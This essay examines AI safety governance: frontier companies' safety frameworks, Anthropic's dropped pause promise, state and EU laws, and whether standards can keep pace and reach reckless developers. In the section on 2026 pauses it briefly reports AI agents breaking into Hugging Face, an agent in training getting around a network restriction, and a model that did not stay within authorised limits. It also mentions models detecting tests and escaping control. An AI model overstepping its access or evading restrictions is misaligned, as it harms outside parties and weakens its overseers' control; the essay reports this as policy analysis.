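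He also learned that a promise can have some force without audits, because a whistleblower or an undercover investigator may expose a farm that breaks it, and customers may then sue for fraud. But all this came from one conversation. The project later produced several dozen case studies, and Karnofsky (2024) published links to them in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*. At that point he had not yet written up what he had learned.

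### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to write their own frameworks, and 17 Chinese developers later made similar commitments, as Pistillo recounts. By March 2026, 12 companies had a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

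The first two steps of the model therefore happened quickly, but each company wrote its own standard, whereas Karnofsky had imagined companies signing up to one that somebody else might have written. Pistillo reports complaints that the differences between these standards make them hard to compare.

All the frameworks are based on "if-then" commitments. For example, if an Anthropic model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon, then the company must use software that blocks dangerous requests, control who gets exemptions, and protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic calls these measures ASL-3 and has applied them since May 2025.

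The three best-known frameworks compare as follows. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's columns describe their 2025 versions:

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Threshold |
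| Manipulating people | None | None | Threshold |
| AI working against its operators | Threshold | Under study | Early approach |
| What crossing a threshold requires | The company's own planned safeguards, with more recommended for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at "High" and also during development at "Critical" | Stronger security and a safety case before release |

Even where the companies agree on a danger, they set different thresholds for it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In its example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use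 it each year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for the same danger requires either an AI researcher better than any human or progress at about five times the 2024 pace. A model that tripled the pace of progress might meet Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's highest one. A standards body could set one definition, and Anthropic suggests that such bodies might also review developers' safety arguments until governments do so.

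### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause development of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this promise with a list of safeguards it plans to use whatever its competitors do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, including protecting model weights against most operations by foreign intelligence agencies. It kept all its existing safeguards.

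Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the change, the company also admits that its thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the results are in.

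A promise to pause also gave the people judging the company's models a reason to say that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could halt the business. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the company replaced that threshold with a higher one.

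In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the change, saying it abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argued that a pause would have shown governments that a leading developer was truly worried, whereas a report in which the company called the risk too high but defended the release would have much less effect. They feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

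Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the revision more favourably, particularly because Anthropic promised more openness in exchange. They were also less worried about losing the promise to pause because they already thought a pause unlikely and the promise had always had an escape clause. The original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version let it do so whenever a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company would not honour.

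Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and reports its progress on them. Every three to six months, it also publishes an assessment of the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, reports that the company met one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its filters for biological weapons, and it compared the results with those of outsiders it paid to do the same. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

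Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is easier to challenge because it sets out its argument claim by claim. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The report includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI, which is hardly independent. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

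This episode is the best test so far of Karnofsky's third step, which largely failed. Anthropic lost some people's trust, but investors later put another $65 billion into the company. A farm that secretly breaks a welfare promise risks being sued for fraud, but a company faces much less risk if it openly rewrites its promise first. Anthropic had done this on a smaller scale in May 2025, when it began applying its ASL-3 security standard and excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from it.

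The promise did influence Anthropic while the goal was within reach. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons requests, and Karnofsky doubts that the company would have made them so hard to get around without something like the policy. Those filters were feasible, but RAND had judged its highest level of security not yet possible, and a promise could not make it possible.

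### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is evidence that voluntary restraint can work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused any work that did not meet stricter controls on the model internally. If-then commitments are meant to trigger this kind of pause. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, with safeguards that refuse advanced hacking requests.

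Its other pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around a network restriction, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

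Withholding a flagship model is expensive, so OpenAI's decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence that safety frameworks restrain companies, because a company whose software has just attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it had promised.

Anthropic also held back after dropping its promise to do so. In April 2026 it added a sentence to its policy to make clear that it could still pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also paused the general release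 of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

According to the essay passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is six weeks or more, and no incident prompted it. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up half of it.

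Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim of a delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could lead to legal penalties. American securities law therefore made the claim more believable than Anthropic's own safety framework could.

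### What the state laws require

California's first attempt at binding rules went well beyond the companies' frameworks. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required yearly audits by outsiders and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. It must publish any significant change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within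 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but it does not name a standard or say how much of one the developer must use. A developer could apparently comply by describing a very modest use. This requirement is much weaker than incorporation by reference, but if a standards body wrote a good test for dangerous capabilities, developers would at least have to consider it in public.

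A law that requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks can discourage ambition. Suppose one company promises 30,000 safety trials and runs 29,000, while another promises 300 and runs 300. Only the first has broken its framework, although it did far more testing. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell a company to promise less.

Anthropic responded to the new legal duties by publishing a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Mowshowitz reproduces criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, who calls the compliance document weaker and complains that it contains nothing binding about the use of models inside the company. If the law applies only to the compliance document, the more ambitious promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy remain as easy to change as before.

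New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. New York set up an office to oversee them, but each developer still writes its own framework.

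Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which would address the complaint that developers assess themselves. But if auditors compare a company only with its own framework, a company with a lenient framework will pass easily, as with ISO/IEC 42001. An outside standard would let auditors hold every developer to the same requirements.

Two other California measures concern those who assess AI systems. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct by them. The first version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. These organisations would have decided what counted as safe enough, and the developers they certified would have gained a safe harbour, meaning a defence against some lawsuits. Neither proposal contained a technical standard for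 AI models, and both would have helped create a profession of assessors before there was much agreement on what to measure.

### How much credit the frameworks deserve

Anthropic claims that the frameworks helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. Williams and Freund go further and call them a foundation for all three. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, since California's SB 53 requires companies to write down thresholds, safeguards and plans for protecting model weights, which several had already been doing for two years.

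The laws follow the form of the companies' frameworks but omit their strongest promise. The early Responsible Scaling Policy called for a pause if a model lacked adequate safeguards, while SB 53 requires a developer to pause only if it has promised to. Lawmakers in both states first passed stricter bills, but the final laws require roughly what the companies already did.

This fits Karnofsky's lesson that early drafts set the level of ambition, but lobbying and fear of losing business to other states would also explain it. Karnofsky now thinks governments will much more readily require practices developers already follow than ones nobody has tried. If he is right, Anthropic's revision could weaken future laws, because legislators can no longer point to a leading company that promises to stop.

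### The White House accord and Congress

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The commitment to an auditor goes further than California's SB 53, which does not require an audit. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment rather than the fine it could face in California for ignoring its published framework.

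A federal law could be stronger than the state laws or could replace them with something weaker. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the bill it was modelled on. He was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

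In his November essay, Amodei opposed broad limits on state laws, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He asked Congress to require risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's training as well as its release. Every developer could then face a compulsory pause, a possibility Anthropic had removed from its own policy nine months earlier.

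Amodei also wants the law to make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic has started to wait 14 days, and he proposes that Congress make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. If legislators again settle for what companies already do, they will choose a wait closer to two weeks.

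## Can standards work fast enough and reach the most dangerous developers?

An outside standard could stop AI companies from setting their own limits on risk. But it has to be finished before it is out of date, and the most dangerous developers have to follow it. Critics add that nobody knows how to show that a very capable system is safe, and that the people who could write the standard have other valuable work to do.

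### Thirty-eight months

The European Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023, and CEN-CENELEC announced the first published one, EN 18286, at the end of July 2026, about 38 months later. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, it would have grown about 700-fold in that time, enough to go from one-minute tasks to 12-hour tasks. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's older estimate, it would still have grown about 43-fold.

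Other documents took less time:

| Document | Months to write | Doublings, at one every four months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE's standard for infectious aerosols | About 4 | 1 | 2-fold |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Just over 9 | 2.3 | 5-fold |
| ISO standard, shortest schedule | 18 | 4.5 | 23-fold |
| ISO standard, longest schedule | 36 | 9 | 500-fold |
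| EN 18286 | 38 | 9.5 | 700-fold |

Some parts of a standard go out of date more slowly than others. A list of hacking tasks may be useless within a year, but a rule that developers must keep their test records for five years is as useful for a model that works alone for a week as for one that only answers questions. Legislation is no faster than standard-setting. The EU AI Act took 39 months from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force.

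The best reply to the objection draws on the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi propose. The main standard would contain only the lasting rules, and a safety institute or similar body would keep the test tasks in an annex that it could revise quickly. They note that a manufacturer can build and test a shipping container from the standard alone, but AI developers also need more detailed specifications below it.

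The benefit is large. If a committee takes two years to write a standard and replaces it every five years, the knowledge behind the standard is two years old when it is published and seven years old just before it is replaced. The average age is four and a half years, or more than 13 doublings. If an institute takes a month to write a set of tasks and replaces the set every month, the average age is six weeks.

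However, a monthly annex could change faster than the law can adopt it. EN 18286 took three months after its adoption to gain legal effect, according to Digital Policy Alert. With the same delay, each edition of the annex would be about three editions out of date when it became binding. The 180-day rule for American toy standards would be even slower. Lawmakers could avoid the delay by requiring developers to pass whatever tasks the institute currently uses, but the institute could then make the law stricter or weaker on its own. Lawmakers would probably want to set at least the acceptable level of risk themselves.

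Certificates also go out of date. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed feared that a certificate for a language model could lose its value soon after issue, because developers keep changing the models. They thought that certifying the organisation might work better. A company's procedures change more slowly than its models, but a certificate for good procedures can give false assurance about a dangerous product. A model certificate that expired after a few months, or after any large rise in the model's test scores, would be more work to maintain but more informative.

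### Leaders and followers

Cihon doubted whether standards can influence the leading developers. In his comment on the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues, he explained that the most advanced organisations usually develop good practices, and standards then spread them to everyone else. A standard therefore raises the minimum but seldom changes what the leaders do. He thought it possible to influence the leaders with standards, but said this would be unusual.

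Raising the minimum could still prevent a catastrophe. Suppose models above a certain level of ability can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The leading developer reaches that level in January, and nine others follow at a steady pace over the next two years. A standard that arrives a year after that January comes too late for the leader, but about half of the others still have to comply before they release such a model.

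Another reader of the essay was more pessimistic and suspected that a developer would have to go well beyond any standard to be safe, so complying with it would only be a distraction. Standards could also slow the most responsible developers, and one of the least responsible could ignore them and win the race to build human-level AI.

Someone who works on standards replied that the leading companies will have plenty of money and face so much public scrutiny that they'll want to be seen taking part. The evidence for this is mixed. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic among the companies that have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, though that standard is undemanding for a leading developer. Their interviewees also reported that few companies adopt international AI standards, and OpenAI is largely absent from the committee that writes them.

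A stronger reply is that everyone should have the same obligations. Suppose a careful developer is two months ahead of a careless one, and the tests in a standard take three months. The careful developer ends up a month behind if it alone runs the tests, but keeps its two-month lead if both have to run them. The commenter's worry is a good argument against relying on a voluntary standard, but a much weaker one against a standard that every leading developer must meet.

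Governments can impose such a standard by making it a condition of selling in their market. The EU's rules cover foreign developers that sell there, and some of those companies may follow the same rules elsewhere to avoid running two systems. In some industries, a few large customers impose standards instead, as when a huge retailer requires its suppliers to get a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that pressure from customers will work as well for AI, because developers sell to so many kinds of business that few customers have that much power.

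Market access has less influence over a developer that does not need the market. A company could keep its best model for its own researchers, or build one for an army. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it mostly leaves research alone until a product is released. A developer that wants to sell in Europe might also risk a fine to reach the market first. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is €600 million. The Act's highest fines, up to 7 per cent of turnover, are for prohibited practices such as social scoring, according to Legal 500. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model, and fine it if it refuses.

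### Nine developers out of ten

A hypothetical example shows how much a standard can reduce risk when one developer doesn't adopt it. Ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If nine of them adopt a standard that cuts their individual risk by 80 per cent, to 0.2 per cent, the overall chance falls to 1 − (0.998⁹ × 0.99), or 2.8 per cent.

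The developer that refuses to join may well be more dangerous than the others. If its own risk is 5 per cent, the total starts higher and falls by a smaller proportion:

| | Tenth developer's risk starts at 1% | Tenth developer's risk starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts the standard | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| Nine developers adopt it | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| All ten adopt it | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the second case, the tenth developer accounts for about three-quarters of the risk that remains after the others adopt the standard. If it adopted the standard too, its own risk would fall by 4 percentage points, as much as the combined reduction from five of the others. People who promote standards should therefore be willing to spend far more effort on this developer than on a typical one. The standard is still useful without it, because the first nine adoptions halve the total risk.

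The same numbers can be used to test the commenter's fear that standards help the reckless. If the tenth developer responded to its rivals' caution by moving faster and taking more risks, its own risk would have to rise from 1 to 7.9 per cent in the first case, or from 5 to 11.6 per cent in the second, to cancel the standard's benefit. Those are large increases, but if the standard cut the others' risk by only 20 per cent, a rise from 1 to 2.8 per cent, or from 5 to 6.7 per cent, would be enough. A weak standard that slows down careful companies could easily do more harm than good, and no study has shown that any AI standard cuts the risk of a catastrophe by even 20 per cent.

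### Buyers who look for the weakest seller

The developers in that example cause catastrophes by accident, so each adds its own share of the risk. DNA providers are different because a dangerous buyer chooses among them. Suppose nine out of ten providers screen orders and catch 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, while the tenth does not screen. A buyer who picks a provider at random has a 14.5 per cent chance of getting dangerous DNA on the first attempt (0.9 × 5 per cent, plus 0.1 × 100 per cent), but a buyer who knows which provider does not screen is certain to get it.

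Screening by the first nine providers does almost nothing to stop the informed buyer, but screening by the tenth could cut that buyer's chance of success from 100 to 5 per cent. If half of dangerous buyers are informed, their average chance of success is still 57 per cent when only nine providers screen. These figures are too pessimistic in one way, since the tenth provider might be unable to make a long or difficult sequence, and a buyer might attract attention while searching for that provider. But they show why nearly complete coverage matters much more for DNA than for accidents at AI companies.

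Deliberate misuse of AI is closer to the DNA case. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, or download one whose developer has published the weights. But a careless AI developer may have a weaker model, whereas a careless DNA provider sells the same molecule as a careful one. If the careless developer is a year behind, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, its model can handle tasks only an eighth as long as the leading models can. A standard that covered just the leading developers would then keep criminals away from the most capable models for about a year. That would be useful if software companies spent the year finding and fixing the weaknesses that such a model could exploit. It would be much less useful if the careless developer were also one of the leaders.

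### When nobody knows how to test a system

Nobody can enforce a safety standard until experts know what counts as safe. In an online discussion of Karnofsky's plan for case studies, one commenter argued that the lack of this knowledge is one of the biggest problems for AI standards. Nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe, and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. Tests that find nothing wrong don't prove that a system is safe, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested.

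Koen Holtman, who was a member of JTC 21, the committee writing the EU's AI standards, replied that experts do not have to agree. If they can't find a way to verify that a type of system is safe enough, the standard will include no way for that system to comply. If the law requires compliance, the company then can't sell the system in the EU or, if it is an online service, offer it to people who live there. Holtman thought the most dangerous technologies would be the easiest cases, because a committee would soon agree that it could not define a test for one known to make systems wildly unpredictable.

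This is a good principle because it puts the burden of ignorance on the company that wants to sell the system instead of on the public, and it gives companies a strong reason to pay for research into better tests. It could also keep harmless products off the market while experts argue, but that is probably acceptable for a system that might cause a catastrophe.

The AI Act follows the principle only in part. A company that cannot use a harmonised standard loses the presumption of conformity, but it can still sell its product because it can argue that it complies in some other way. Holtman acknowledged that companies unable to comply with the standards may have legal ways to sell, but he said these were not a loophole for evading all expert scrutiny, though for most high-risk systems that depends on whose experts count.

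In most cases the company can also judge that argument itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that seven of the eight categories of listed high-risk uses go through "internal control", which doesn't involve a notified body (an outside organisation approved to examine products). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documents to assess whether the product meets the requirements, and checks that its design process matches those documents. The system might go on sale before any engineer outside the company has looked at it. Authorities can demand the documents later and penalise the company if its reasoning was poor, but by then the system may have caused irreversible harm.

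Biometric systems, the eighth category, sometimes need an outside examination. The provider can usually choose which notified body does it, so a company with a doubtful product could look for a lenient one. The provider has no such choice if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, because a public authority then takes the place of the notified body.

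Holtman's claim is stronger for the most capable general-purpose models because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission assesses any alternative method of compliance. But the Act does not require providers to wait for approval before release, and the Commission would have to judge whether a method is adequate without the agreed test that the experts failed to find.

Committees and lawmakers can also avoid refusing a product. A committee that cannot agree on a safety test may agree instead on a procedure that companies can follow to comply. When the EU's standards were late, lawmakers postponed the duties and allowed companies to keep selling. A law that applied Holtman's principle would have to bar the release of any system above some level of ability until an independent assessor had verified it by an accepted method. It would also have to cover use inside the company,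 since a ban on release would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control during training.

### The researchers' time

Writing AI safety standards may not be the best use of time, even for people who favour them. A researcher who sits on a standards committee has less time to work out how to test a model or to advise a legislator. O'Keefe and colleagues urge more safety researchers to join standards bodies, but acknowledge in their notes that the work is slow and expensive, that it may not always be worthwhile, and that researchers should not reallocate their time lightly.

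People can easily underestimate the time that standards work takes because newcomers need so long to become useful. An expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that large companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. At five hours a week, the 18 months that a newcomer may need to learn the procedures come to about 390 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work. The company's expert works that many hours in about five weeks. If ten researchers each join a committee for one project and then leave, they may spend 3,900 hours mostly learning the procedures.

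Cihon's solution is for AI companies to employ dedicated staff who follow the standards bodies and ask researchers for help only when they need it, perhaps by inviting one to a single meeting or sending out a draft for comments. Large companies in other industries already do this. A specialist who stays for ten projects has to learn the procedures only once. Cihon suggested that individuals could do the same for the wider AI safety community, and gave the example of Tony Barrett, who has worked on NIST's guidance for managing AI risks.

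People can also comment on drafts without joining a committee. NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have both tried collecting comments from a wider range of people and passing them on. Commenting takes only a few hours, but some civil society members in Roberts and Ziosi's study doubted that anything short of full participation would give them real influence. Small, continuing grants would let more academics and people from poorer countries participate fully.

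Whether time spent on standards would be better spent on legislation depends on what the law leaves to the standard. If legislators are going to cite a standard anyway, a few well-informed committee members could affect what thousands of companies have to do, and hardly anyone else on the committee may be thinking about catastrophes. But an excellent standard achieves little if no law or customer requires it. In Europe, someone worried about catastrophic risk would probably have done more good by working on the code of practice for nine months than by working for three years on EN 18286, which barely covers such risk. The choice would be different if CEN and CENELEC began a standard to replace the code.

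Nobody has good figures for any of this. Cihon noted that the effect of taking part in standards work is hard to measure, and he urged participants to publish their proposals so that researchers can study them. Researchers could then see whether a proposal reached the final text, but not whether someone else would have made it anyway.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that creating a new standards body would take several years, and that people who discover how to make AI safe cannot count on adding standards afterwards. The sensible compromise is probably for most researchers to keep doing research while a few paid specialists learn the committees' procedures now, so that they can turn a good test into a standard once one exists.
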